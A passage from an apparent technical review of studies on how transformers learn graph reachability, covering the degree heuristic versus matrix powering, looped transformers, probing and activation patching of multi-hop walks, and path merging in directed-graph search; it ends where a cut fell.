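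| Graph | Pairs with no path | Connected pairs out of reach | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains of four nodes | 16 | 0 | 720 | 0 |
| One chain of eight nodes | 0 | 10 | 0 | 49,302 |
| A chain of five and a chain of three | 15 | 1 | 648 | 2,772 |

The first graph is disconnected and within capacity, and it pushes the J part down. The second is connected and beyond capacity, and it pushes the J part up, because a connected graph has no pairs that could be falsely connected. Ye and colleagues prove that the two kinds of graph have these effects in general, although for the first kind they have to assume that the penalty outweighs any remaining reward.

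Their theorem about individual graphs does not determine the effect of the third kind of graph, which is disconnected but also beyond capacity. A single pair of nodes, the two ends of the five-node chain, outweighs 15 pairs with no path, but only until φ for that pair has risen from 0.01 to about 0.04. By then its weight has dropped to 23 and the two forces balance. On a connected graph, the J part keeps growing until every pair has a high score.

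This third kind matters because random graphs are often disconnected. Only about 14% of random eight-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.2 are connected. Almost none of the 20-node graphs used to train the standard transformer are connected, since they have about 15 edges on average and connecting 20 nodes takes at least 19. If that model learned a heuristic from long distances, it did so mostly from disconnected graphs, for which the theory makes no firm prediction.

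### What the proof assumes

Ye and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training removes the J part completely. The weights must be non-negative, so training resets any weight that falls below zero. The weight matrices must start in the symmetric form Λ⊗I + Γ⊗J, which training then preserves. Each training step must use the average over all possible graphs instead of a sample. The loss is the one above plus a small penalty on the squared weights, which stops them from growing without limit. Under these assumptions, training approaches points where no small permitted change would lower the loss, although it might keep moving between several such points.

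The two phases do not seem to depend on this idealised setting, since they also appeared in the one-layer model, which was trained on a fixed sample of graphs with no constraints on its weights.

The proof relies mainly on a further assumption, which Ye and colleagues call the dominance condition. It requires the penalty on the model's J part to be larger than the reward wherever training ends. If the J part were not zero at such a point, shrinking it would lower the loss, so training could not have ended there. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition also depends on the model's scores at the end of training, so one cannot check it from the training graphs beforehand.

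Read literally, the condition also fails whenever the J part is zero, because the penalty and the reward are then both zero. The sensible reading is that training cannot end with a J part that adds more to the loss through false connections than it saves elsewhere. The theorem does not determine whether a given set of training graphs would produce such a J part.

Without the J part, a non-negative model never connects nodes in separate components, but it may still miss connected pairs. For example, weights that make each node attend only to itself have no J part, as the previous section showed. Ye and colleagues conclude from their proof that the model reaches its full capacity of 3ᴸ, but the lemma they cite shows only that it reaches no further. Whether it reaches 3ᴸ depends on Λ, and therefore on whether the training graphs contain distances that require it.

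### Training on graphs of limited diameter

The analysis suggests a simple remedy, leaving out training graphs whose diameter exceeds the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this with the one-layer disentangled model and eight-node graphs, keeping only those with a diameter of 3 or less. The energy share of the I part rose to nearly 100%, higher than in the model trained on all graphs, and the J part stayed small.

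They then varied the diameter limit and the edge probability, and tested each model on graphs of two separate chains. The chains had length 2 or 3, apparently counted in edges, since two chains of three edges use all eight nodes.

- With a limit of 2, models could handle the shorter chains but not the longer ones.
- With a limit of 3, which is exactly the capacity, they did well on both, provided that the edge probability was between about 0.1 and 0.32.
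- With a limit of 4, they struggled on both.

The last result is good evidence for the theory. Training on graphs of diameter 4 gives a model extra practice with long paths, yet it hurt performance on chains of only two edges. This makes sense if the model learned to connect distant nodes by a rule that also connects separate components.

The failure with a limit of 2 shows that graphs of smaller diameter are not always better training data. The theory alone does not predict this failure. In a non-negative model, any positive value of λ₂₂ produces a positive score at distance 3, even if no such distances occurred in training. Real models can have negative weights, so if no connected pair in the training graphs is three edges apart, training need not keep the scores of such pairs positive. To learn the full reach of matrix powering, the models needed graphs at their capacity and very few beyond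 it.

It is less clear how small the proportion of training graphs beyond capacity must be. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues mixed graphs within and beyond capacity in different proportions. With a small proportion beyond capacity, the I share stayed high and the one-layer model still got every two-chain graph right. As the proportion grew, the I share and the accuracy fell together. The threshold of roughly 90% mentioned earlier comes from this result. One would expect them to fall together if the J part causes the errors, but the experiment does not establish that the I share itself determines the accuracy, because both changed with the mix of graphs.

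The proportion of graphs beyond capacity can also be a misleading measure of how many difficult pairs a model sees. Ye and colleagues therefore define ρ, the average fraction of the n² entries in the connectivity table that belong to connected pairs beyond capacity. For a one-layer model, an eight-node graph made up of a five-node chain and three single nodes has two such entries out of 64, or 3%. If one training graph in ten looks like this and the rest are within capacity, ρ is 0.3%. A single chain of eight nodes has 20 such entries, or 31%, so the same proportion of those graphs would make ρ ten times as large. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model still learns the algorithm when ρ is below some positive threshold, but they do not give a number.

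Training data also determine whether a model learns a shortcut or a general method in other tasks. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer avoids relying on fixed positions when its training data are diverse enough, even though that shortcut would solve the training sequences. In the graph experiments, however, adding variety through graphs with longer distances made the result worse. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that small transformers could also learn to search directed graphs when they had the right training distribution.

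### Does the remedy work for standard transformers?

Ye and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a two-layer standard transformer but left out all 20-node graphs with a diameter above 9. The new model generalised to two ten-node chains, while the model trained on all graphs still failed. The restriction also improved accuracy on two ten-node cliques.

This result is striking because the restriction removes so little. At most about 18% of the training graphs have a diameter above 9, based on a count of the possible shortest paths of ten edges, and at most about one node pair in 800 is that far apart. The restriction also adds no chains or cliques to the training data. It is hard to see why removing these graphs should help with cliques, where all distances are 1, unless the model had been learning a rule from them that also affects close nodes.

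The one-layer models tolerated a small proportion of graphs beyond capacity, but the standard transformer evidently did not, even though its proportion was also small. It may be more sensitive to such graphs, or its failure may have an additional cause.

Results from the deeper models suggest an additional cause. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, and a 20-node graph can have a diameter of at most 19, so every training graph is within the model's capacity. According to the theory, such a model should not have needed the heuristic. But Ye and colleagues report that adding layers did not help and that all the models failed to generalise.

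Part of the explanation could be that a three-layer model trained on 20-node graphs never sees a graph at its capacity. Ye and colleagues stress the importance of such graphs and conclude that extra depth alone does not produce the algorithm. But their one-layer experiments suggest that lacking such graphs only shortens a model's reach. Models trained on diameters up to 2 could still handle chains of two edges. By analogy, a three-layer model trained on all 20-node graphs should handle a distance of 9, which occurs in its training data. Graphs beyond capacity therefore seem to be one cause of the failure, but probably not the only one.

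Ye and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that their theory applies to standard transformers. One is the limit at distance 9, but this limit appeared in models that failed on chains and cliques, so it doesn't show that a model has learned the correct method.

The other is that the model treats a graph almost the same way after its nodes are renumbered. Ye and colleagues renumber the nodes of a graph, run the model on both versions and compare the two output tables after matching up the nodes. They do the same for earlier layers by applying the final output matrix to the hidden state. The tables were very similar at every layer. This makes the split into an I part and a J part more relevant to standard transformers, since the split follows from the same kind of symmetry. The result does not favour either part, because a node keeps its degree when renumbered, so a model that used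 only the degree heuristic would pass this test perfectly.

The "standard" transformer in these experiments also differs from a language model in ways that favour matrix powering:

- Its attention uses ReLU divided by n in place of softmax, so a zero score can remain zero.
- It has no causal mask, so every node can receive information from every other.
- It receives the adjacency matrix directly, one row per token.

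Otherwise, it is much closer to an ordinary transformer than the disentangled model is. It adds each layer's output to the hidden state, normalises the hidden state and has feed-forward networks, with one attention head per layer and 512 numbers per token. The experiments therefore show that the training graphs still have their effect when these components are added, but not that they would with softmax, a causal mask or a list of edges as input.

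Ye and colleagues state in their abstract that the right training data make both kinds of transformer "learn the exact algorithm". The disentangled model's weights directly support this claim. For the standard model, the claim rests on the model's answers for chains and cliques, and the paper reports no comparable evidence from inside the model. It does not divide the weights into an I part and a J part, train a probe to find A³ or A⁹ in the hidden states, or use activation patching to test whether the answer depends on them.

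Those answers make it unlikely that the restricted model uses the degree heuristic, but it could still use a correct method other than matrix powering. With 512 numbers per token, a single token has room for all 190 possible edges of a 20-node graph, so the model could in principle gather the whole graph at one token and leave the rest to the feed-forward networks. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had to exclude this loophole from their lower bound. Two layers of feed-forward computation may well be too little for this in practice, and matrix powering is the simpler explanation for a limit at exactly 9. Deciding between the two explanations would require looking for the powers of A in the restricted model's hidden states.

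## Looped transformers: more steps and readable intermediate states

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding each loop's output into the next. To test for matrix powering, researchers can run a trained block for more loops than it had in training and check whether the longest path it can detect keeps growing as it would under repeated multiplication. They can also read the hidden state after each loop, where intermediate results should appear if the model uses matrix powering.

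Two studies from October 2026 do this with different models. Yang and colleagues use a block simple enough that a short formula gives its output after any number of loops. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) use small causal transformers that read a graph as text, much as a language model would.

### A block that cubes its input

The model of Yang and colleagues has one token per node, and its hidden state H is an n × n table. H starts as P, a rescaled adjacency matrix. P contains 1/(2k) for every edge, where k is the largest number of neighbours of any node, and its diagonal entries make each row sum to 1. In a chain, for example, k is 2, so a middle node has 1/4 for each neighbour and 1/2 for itself, while an end node has 1/4 for its only neighbour and 3/4 for itself.

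Each row of P can be read as the probabilities for the next step of a random walk, and the powers of P give the probabilities after several steps. Each power of P is positive in the same places as the corresponding power of A with self-loops. Higher powers of P approach the training target, as entries within a component of s nodes approach 1/s and entries between components stay at zero.

Each loop computes

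$$H_{t+1} = \mathcal{N}\big(H_t W H_t^{\top} H_t V\big),$$

where 𝒩 divides every row by its sum. There is no softmax, feed-forward network or residual connection. To get an answer for nodes i and j, the model divides the entry for the pair by the square root of the product of the two nodes' diagonal entries, and says "connected" if the result exceeds a threshold, ½ in the experiments. Without this division, pairs in large components would get low scores merely because 1/s is small.

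The analysis assumes that both weight matrices are combinations of E, which has 1/n in every position, and F = I − E:

$$W = aF + bE, \qquad V = cF + dE,$$

with all four numbers positive. Only the ratio γ = ac/(bd) then affects the output. (This γ is not the coefficient of the J part in the earlier sections.) After t loops the hidden state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big).$$

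The formula follows from splitting P into E and P − E. The product of these two parts is zero because every row and column of P sums to 1. Attention multiplies three copies of the hidden state, so it cubes each part separately. E stays E, and P − E becomes P³ − E. The weights then multiply the first part by bd and the second by ac. Dividing by the row sum, bd, leaves E + γ(P³ − E). The next loop cubes everything again, including γ, and adds one more factor of γ, so the exponents of γ are 0, 1, 4, 13, 40 and so on.

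If γ = 1, the two copies of E cancel and the model computes exactly P to the power 3ᵗ. If γ is below 1, the hidden state still contains this power, but the power's weight shrinks with every loop and the state approaches E, in which all pairs of nodes look equally connected.

A value below 1 corresponds to a positive J part in the combined weights. In the disentangled transformer, the J part compared node degrees. Here every row sums to 1, so J adds the same amount to every pair's attention score, regardless of degree. This makes every pair look slightly connected, which is an even cruder rule than the degree heuristic.

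### How training sets γ

Suppose the model trains with K loops, and write q for the weight of the graph part after those K loops. The average loss over the training graphs is

$$\tfrac12\big[\kappa(1-q)^2 + \delta q^2\big], \qquad q = \gamma^{(3^K-1)/2}.$$

Here κ is the average number of components per graph, minus one. The other quantity, δ, is the average squared difference between P to the power 3ᴷ and the target, summed over all entries. It measures how unevenly the rows are still spread when training stops the loop. Reducing q blurs the distinction between components, which costs more when there are many of them. It also dampens the remaining unevenness, which lowers the loss. The best compromise is q = κ/(κ + δ), or

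$$\gamma = \Big(1+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}\Big)^{-2/(3^K-1)}.$$

For example, if K = 2 and δ/κ = 0.5, then γ = 1.5^(−1/4) ≈ 0.904. The table shows what happens when this block runs for more loops than the two used in training. The last column gives the highest score that two nodes in different components can get when the graph has two components of equal size. A score above 0.5 is a false connection.

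| Loops | Power of P | Weight of the graph part | Highest score between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.017 | 0.97 |

The scores reach these maximum values once the rows have evened out within each component. On such a graph with two equal components, the block gives the correct answer after two loops but marks every pair of nodes as connected after three. With eight equal components, the highest score after three loops is only 0.25, and the false connections begin at the fourth loop.

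Ye and colleagues similarly found that connected graphs strengthen the J part. If all training graphs were connected, κ and the best q would both be zero, and the model would connect every pair. But here, even a graph whose pairs are all within the model's reach can be harmful training data. The target is an even spread of 1/s, so such a graph usually leaves some error and pulls γ below 1. In the theory of Ye and colleagues, such a graph does not reward the J part once its connected pairs have high scores.

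### The extrapolation window

A graph may need many loops before its connected pairs score above the threshold, but too many loops create false connections. Yang and colleagues call the range between these two limits the extrapolation window. The lower limit depends on the test graph, and long chains need the most loops. The upper limit depends on both the graph and γ, and therefore on how the block was trained.

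One experiment trained a block with three loops on graphs of eight separate four-node chains and tested it on two separate chains of 16 nodes. With six loops, it classified every pair of nodes correctly. With too few loops it missed connections within the chains, and with too many it predicted connections between the two chains.

By the formula, the answers should be exact from five loops to ten for these training graphs, where γ is about 0.99998. This range is wider than the one in the paper's introduction, which describes six loops as succeeding "while fewer or more loops fail". The two ends of a 16-node chain score about 0.09 after four loops and 0.68 after five. At eleven loops, the score between the chains passes 0.5.

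The threshold sets the lower end of this window, not the 3ᴸ limit of the disentangled transformer. Three loops reach 27 edges, and the ends of the chain are only 15 edges apart, so their entry is already positive, but it is too small compared with the diagonal entries to pass the threshold. The distance at which a model begins to fail therefore depends on both the power it has computed and how it turns its hidden state into an answer.

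The pattern was the same on random graphs. Yang and colleagues trained blocks with two, three and four loops on 8,192 graphs of 128 nodes, averaging 0.8 neighbours per node. They tested each block on graphs of the same density and on denser ones. Accuracy rose with the number of test loops and then fell, and blocks with more training loops succeeded over a wider range. The range the paper could prove in advance was narrower than the observed one.

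A larger experiment measured how the window depends on the training graphs and the number of training loops. Each graph had 8,192 nodes, split into chains of equal length, with any leftover nodes isolated. The table shows the longest chain for which a model solved that length and all shorter ones with one fixed number of test loops. The longest chain tested had 4,096 nodes. A dash marks a combination that the experiment did not include.

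| Nodes per training chain | 5 training loops | 6 loops | 7 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,000 | 4,096 | – | – |
| 21 | 96 | 1,549 | 4,096 | – |
| 34 | 56 | 245 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 56 | 31 | 98 | 618 | 4,096 |
| 93 | 32 | – | 173 | 1,024 |

With five training loops, longer training chains mostly made the model worse. The model trained on 56-node chains could not even solve chains of that length, although five loops reach 243 edges. The rows had not evened out enough after five loops, so training produced a lower γ. These are best-case results, because the number of test loops was chosen using the test results. In practice, one would have to choose it beforehand. Yang and colleagues prove that one can make a safe choice from the training data alone if the model is trained with enough loops for the training graphs.

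### What failure after many loops means

A model that solves a graph after six loops but gets it wrong after twelve may still have learned matrix powering. In the example with γ = 0.904, the formula gives a hidden state after four loops that connects every pair of nodes but still contains P⁸¹ with a weight of 0.017. Subtracting 1/n from each entry, dividing by that weight and adding 1/n back would recover P⁸¹ exactly. The error comes from the constant background and the fixed threshold. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would erase the graph part only after about six loops, when its weight falls to roughly 10⁻¹⁶.

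A rise and fall in accuracy is not evidence for matrix powering either, since looped models that work in other ways show it too. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained looped models to follow chains of up to 12 facts stored in their weights. A model trained with eight loops could follow chains of 19 facts when it ran for more loops. Its margin in favour of the right answer peaked and then declined with further loops.

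In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave looped models sequences of rearrangements of four objects and asked for the combined effect of the first one, the first two, and so on. For one group of models, accuracy on sequences of 32 rearrangements was 69% after eight loops, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. These models worked through the sequence from the start at a roughly constant speed, rather than combining it by repeated doubling.

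How the errors change is more informative than the fact that they return. In Yang and colleagues' formula, missed connections disappear as the powers grow. Later, once the rows have evened out, false connections appear, first between the largest components, regardless of how many edges their nodes have. A model that relied on degrees would instead connect high-degree nodes in separate components.

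### How much of the algorithm the starting weights supply

Yang and colleagues' formula is strong evidence about what their block computes, but it is weak evidence that training leads to matrix powering, because every block in the family aF + bE computes powers of P mixed with a constant. Training can adjust the mixture but cannot replace the powers with another method. The proof assumes that the weights start in this family and that every numbering of the nodes is equally likely in the training data. Together, these assumptions keep the weights in the family.

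In the experiments with random graphs and with chains in 8,192-node graphs, the weights started as identity matrices, so γ = 1. The untrained block therefore already computed P to the power 3ᵗ exactly and would never have made a false connection. Training then moved it slightly away from pure matrix powering because that lowered the loss at the training depth. The four-node-chain experiment is a better test of learning in this respect because γ started at about 0.96 and rose almost to 1.

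Raising γ is harder when training uses many loops. With K loops, the gradient contains a factor of γ to the power (3ᴷ − 1)/2. At γ = 0.96, this factor is about 0.2 for four loops but less than a millionth for six. Starting from γ = 0.96, blocks trained with up to four loops reached the optimum, while blocks with six or eight stayed close to their initial loss under the same compute budget.

Further runs trained all 32,768 weights with Adam, a standard optimiser. Four training loops worked best on the smaller compute budget. With ten times as much compute, models with four or six loops solved every type of test graph, but those with eight still did not improve on their starting weights. Starting at γ = 0.999 made six and eight loops work on the smaller budget too, although a block with that starting value already did well on hard graphs before training.

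A related proof gives training a larger role. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, study a looped transformer that receives a data matrix X and a random vector a, and must find the direction in which the data vary most. The standard power method for this task multiplies a by XXᵀ repeatedly and rescales it to length 1 each time. Training adjusts a single number ρ, which makes the output after L loops

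$$\frac{(I+\rho XX^{\top})^L a}{\lVert (I+\rho XX^{\top})^L a\rVert}.$$

Initially ρ is zero, so the model returns *a* unchanged. As ρ grows without limit during training, XXᵀ outweighs I and the output approaches that of the power method, even though the loss depends only on the final answer. But like the connectivity proof, this result depends on symmetric data and specially arranged initial weights.

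The power method multiplies a vector by the same matrix, XXᵀ, in every loop, so despite its name it does not compute powers of the matrix. On a graph, the equivalent would be to multiply a single list by A, which advances one edge per loop. The connectivity model instead cubes the whole table, which triples its reach each loop. After six loops, the first method covers six edges and the second covers 729. A looped model could use either method, so one has to find out which one a trained model uses.

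### A task with a known answer at every step

Sesodia and colleagues chose a task that makes the individual steps visible. Their graph is a directed cycle of 16 nodes in random order, so each node has exactly one successor. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops H from 1 to 15. The model must name the node reached after H hops. For example, if the cycle includes 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, four hops from 3 lead to 9, passing through 11, 6 and 2.

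In matrix terms, A has a single 1 in each row, and so does every power of A. The answer is the position of the 1 in the start node's row of Aᴴ. This differs from reachability, because every node of a cycle can reach every other. The question is which node lies exactly H steps away. But a model can use the same two methods to find it, either multiplying the start node's row by A one hop at a time, or computing A², A⁴ and A⁸ for all nodes and combining the powers it needs.

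Sesodia and colleagues trained models that resemble language models much more than those in the connectivity experiments do, with softmax attention, feed-forward networks, a causal mask and next-token prediction. They compared looped models with untied ones, in which every layer has its own weights. A looped model that runs a four-layer block eight times, written 4 × 8, performs as many layer computations as a 32-layer untied model but has 3.2 million parameters instead of 25.7 million. Training began with single hops and gradually added longer walks. The loss covered only the prompt and answer tokens, not the intermediate nodes.

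A run counted as solving the task if accuracy was at least 80% for every number of hops. At the main learning rate, the 8 × 4, 4 × 8 and 2 × 16 models each solved it in at least four of five runs. The untied 32-layer model and a 16 × 2 model never solved it. No model with eight or fewer layer computations succeeded.

At a lower learning rate, however, the untied model solved the task in four of five runs and the 4 × 8 model in all five. The untied model also solved it in two of five runs at the original rate when Sesodia and colleagues added a prediction loss at three intermediate layers. Looping therefore made the task easier to learn, but training can also find a solution without it.

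Longer cycles were difficult for both kinds of model. On a 16-node cycle, a walk of more than eight hops has a shorter backward route, so the task never requires more than eight steps. On a 32-node cycle, every walk of up to 15 hops is the shortest route. Of three 4 × 8 models, one learned walks of up to six hops, one learned only single hops, and one did not learn even those. None of the three untied models learned walks of more than one hop.

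### The order in which hops appear

To find the intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each hop on the hidden state at the token just before the answer. They report selectivity, a probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, and count a node as readable when selectivity reaches 0.5. The table gives the first layer at which this happened for four-hop walks, in three runs of each model at the lower learning rate.

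| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped 4 × 8 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped 4 × 8 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

All these models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. In the looped models, the nodes appeared in order, several layers apart. In the untied models, most nodes appeared close together near the end. The probes read only one token, so an untied model could have done much of the work at other tokens during its first 25 layers and then gathered the results at the probed token. With the extra loss at intermediate layers, the nodes in the untied model also appeared in order, but at uneven intervals.

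For walks of eight hops, the pace depended on the number of loops available:

- The 2 × 16 model advanced about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by the twelfth loop. No further hop became readable in the spare loops.
- The 4 × 8 model also averaged about one hop per loop. It took about two loops over the first hop and caught up later by making two hops in one loop.
- The 8 × 4 model made several hops in each loop.

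All three designs had 32 layer computations in total and used roughly three or four of them for each hop. The 8 × 4 model covered several hops per loop because each of its loops contains eight layers, so its progress per layer was similar to that of the other designs.

Probes also showed that the model does not take the shorter backward route, even for walks of 12 hops, where four steps backward would have been enough. In the one 2 × 16 run that Sesodia and colleagues examined for this, probes could read all 12 nodes of the forward route, with peak selectivities between 0.92 and 0.96. For the three intermediate nodes of the backward route, the peak selectivity was 0.29.

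One 2 × 16 run did not form a staircase. It answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, and its answer appeared by the tenth loop, but hops 2 to 7 never became readable. Either it stored the intermediate nodes in a form or place that the probes missed, or it used another method. Models with the same design, trained on the same task, may therefore solve it differently.

### Moving a half-finished walk to another prompt

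Probes may be able to read a node that has no effect on the answer. Sesodia and colleagues first used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer after each loop to show what the model would output if it stopped there. In one 4 × 8 run, the output after loop t was the node at hop t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh. Nodes from earlier hops had a probability of at most 0.10, although probes could still read them for about two more loops. However, only one run of each design showed such a sequence. In the others, the output layer produced only the final answer.

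The causal test was activation patching. They ran the model on a second prompt, the donor, with the same cycle but a different start node. After a chosen loop, they copied the donor's hidden states at the token just before the answer and at the answer's first digit into the original run, then let the remaining loops run as usual. If these states hold the walk's progress, the model should finish the donor's walk.

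In two of the three main runs of the 4 × 8 model, copying after the second loop always produced the donor's answer for six-hop walks, even though the walk had completed only about one hop by then. In the third run, this required copying after the sixth loop, when a six-hop walk is roughly complete. Before then, information elsewhere in the prompt evidently still affected that model's answers.

The test confirms that the copied states control the answer, but not how the model computes it. A donor state that stored only the start node would also produce the donor's answer if the model then looked up where that node leads in six hops.

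A second, more specific version of the test uses a donor with a different cycle but the same start node. If the state after some loop encodes only that the walk is now at node 14, the remaining hops should follow the original prompt's edges from there, and the model should output a node that is the answer to neither prompt. A model that looks up one edge at a time would naturally produce this result.

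The models mostly did not answer with the expected node. In one run of the 4 × 8 model, the expected node made up 19% of the answers when the copying took place after the fifth loop. In the other four runs it stayed at or below 6%, the rate for guessing among 16 nodes, and no run of the 2 × 16 model did better. The hidden state therefore contains more than the name of the current node, or represents it in a way that depends on the prompt. It may record the next edge's position in the shuffled list, which would point to the wrong edge in another prompt. The paper does not determine which explanation is correct.

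### One hop at a time or by doubling

The order in which nodes became readable is evidence against doubling. A model that repeatedly squared its matrix would compute where every node leads after two, four and eight hops. For an eight-hop question, the computation at the token before the answer would not require the third, fifth, sixth or seventh node. Yet in most looped runs, these nodes became readable one after another, at a fairly steady rate. This pattern is expected if the model repeatedly multiplies a single list by A, though the failed transfer between cycles means the simplest version of this explanation is incomplete.

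A looped model could double the number of lookups it covers with each loop. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a one-layer model by Saunshi and colleagues that follows a chain of p lookups in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, so eight lookups take five loops and 64 take eight. However, its designers chose the weights by hand rather than training the model.

Zhang and colleagues used the rearrangement experiments to test whether having too few loops would push training towards such a method. They trained some models with a number of loops that grew with the logarithm of the sequence length. For 32 rearrangements, this gave eight loops, more than the five rounds needed to combine neighbours in pairs. The models still worked through the sequence from the start, at about two positions per loop, and ran out of loops before the end. When the number of loops was proportional to the length, the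 models learned almost exactly the speed they needed, which was one position per loop with as many loops as rearrangements and four per loop with a quarter as many.

Patching supported this picture. Damaging the hidden state at one position affected only later positions that the model had not yet solved. However, Zhang and colleagues note that they did not establish whether a faster method would have been equally easy to learn.

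The speed can vary even within one model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow a permutation for eight hops in eight loops. The output advanced mainly one node per loop on some walks and mainly two on others. Once the output reached the answer, it stayed there even when the model ran for 16 loops, so extra loops are not always harmful.

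They then took a model trained with six loops, froze its weights, and trained a small linear layer to adjust the hidden state before one more loop. One version of this layer made the block advance one hop with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two hops with 98.2% accuracy. The linear layer processes each token separately, so it could not have looked up any edges. The same block can therefore perform different steps depending on the state it receives. Since the block has two layers, two hops per loop could mean one hop per layer.

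The tasks may explain much of the difference from the connectivity models. Those models receive the whole matrix and must answer for all pairs of nodes, so powers of the matrix are directly useful. The permutation models receive a list of edges and a question about one start node. Sesodia and colleagues also trained on every walk length, so each intermediate node was the correct answer to a shorter question. This rewards a method that goes through the nodes in order.

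## Directed graphs: merging sets of reachable nodes

The looped models that learned to walk around a cycle seemed to follow one route from one start node. An ordinary transformer that also receives a list of edges and a single question can learn to work on many nodes in parallel. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, December 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) describes such a model and calls the model's method path merging. The hidden state at a node's token holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer can enlarge that set by joining it with the set held at another node. Joining two such sets can double the distance covered, as squaring a matrix does, but the two methods can give different results when paths branch.

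### The next-step task

The graphs are directed and have no cycles. The model receives the edges in random order, then a start node and a goal node, and must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. In the paper's example, the edges are 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The right answer is 3, because 4 leads only to 1.

The goal is always reachable, so the model never has to report that no path exists. It still has to identify which of the start node's neighbours leads to the goal, and this is a reachability question about each neighbour.

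Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of an example by its lookahead,

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where P is the path from the start to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start without meeting P. Both kinds of path matter because a model can also answer by elimination. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, searching two steps is enough to rule the wrong branches out. In the example above, both branches have two edges, so the lookahead is 2.

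### Naive, star and balanced graphs

The experiments used three ways of generating graphs. The naive method puts the nodes in a line, gives each one between one and four parents among the nodes before it, and then picks a start and a goal at random. This nearly always produces short searches, with a lookahead of 1 or 2 in most examples and almost never above 6.

In a star graph, several chains of equal length lead outwards from the start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

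The balanced method chooses a lookahead L uniformly at random, builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, and adds wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges. If the graph had only these parts, the model would have easy clues, because the start would be the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The method therefore adds a chain that leads into the start node. It also adds extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. It attaches the extra nodes preferentially to nodes that already have many edges, so a few nodes end up with high degrees.

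The transformer had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. It received each token's value and position as separate one-hot codes, which are lists of 0s with a single 1. Each model trained on 883 million freshly generated examples of up to 41 nodes. The table gives each model's accuracy on new examples, in per cent. The last six columns show results for balanced graphs with the stated lookahead.

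| Training graphs | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

An accuracy near 50% at large lookaheads is no better than guessing. At lookaheads of 14 or more, a 41-node graph has room for only two full branches, so guessing between them is right half the time. At a lookahead of 5, more branches fit and guessing does worse, which explains why the model trained on naive graphs seems to improve as the problems get harder.

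That model scored 99% on the kind of graph it was trained on, so it would have passed an ordinary held-out test. Testing it on the balanced graphs revealed its limit at a lookahead of 4. The model trained on star graphs, by contrast, handled long searches but got a third of the naive examples wrong, perhaps because no node in a star graph has two parents.

Ye and colleagues found that training data can teach a model the degree heuristic when it includes distances too long for the model's depth to cover. This finding need not conflict with the success of the balanced distribution. If reach doubles with each layer, six layers are more than enough for 20 steps, so the balanced graphs supplied long searches without exceeding the model's capacity.

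### Reconstructing the computation for one input

To find out how the trained models search, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that does not assume a particular algorithm at the outset. For each input, it builds a computation graph, a record of which token passed which information to which other token, layer by layer. It has four main stages:

1. Find the important attention operations. The method takes one attention weight at a time, sets it to zero or raises it to the largest value in its row, and runs the model again. In the last layer, an operation counts as important if the score of the model's answer drops by more than 0.4. In earlier layers, it also counts if it noticeably changes an important attention weight in the last layer.
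2. Find what each important operation depends on. The method replaces one node number in the input with an unused one, or deletes the code for one position. It keeps the earlier attention patterns fixed and checks whether the match between the query and the key changes by more than a threshold. If it does, the tokens involved must hold information about that node or position.
3. Check that the information could have got there. At the start, each token holds only its own value and position. An operation is explainable if both tokens already hold everything it depends on. The receiving token then also holds whatever the operation depended on at the sending token.
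4. Work backwards from the output and discard every operation that has no explainable route to it.

The researchers raised weights in the first stage because some tokens attended strongly to every token except one, and that one token carried the information.

They then sorted the remaining operations. A path merge joins the set of reachable nodes at one token with the set at another. The model can match the two tokens by a node that both sets contain, or by position, when one token holds a node that is a single step from the other's set. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) found both kinds of matching in a four-layer model that followed chains of four steps. The model matched token values in one early layer and positions in later layers.

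An input counted as explained by path merging if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token to the last token of the input.

### How often the analysis found path merging

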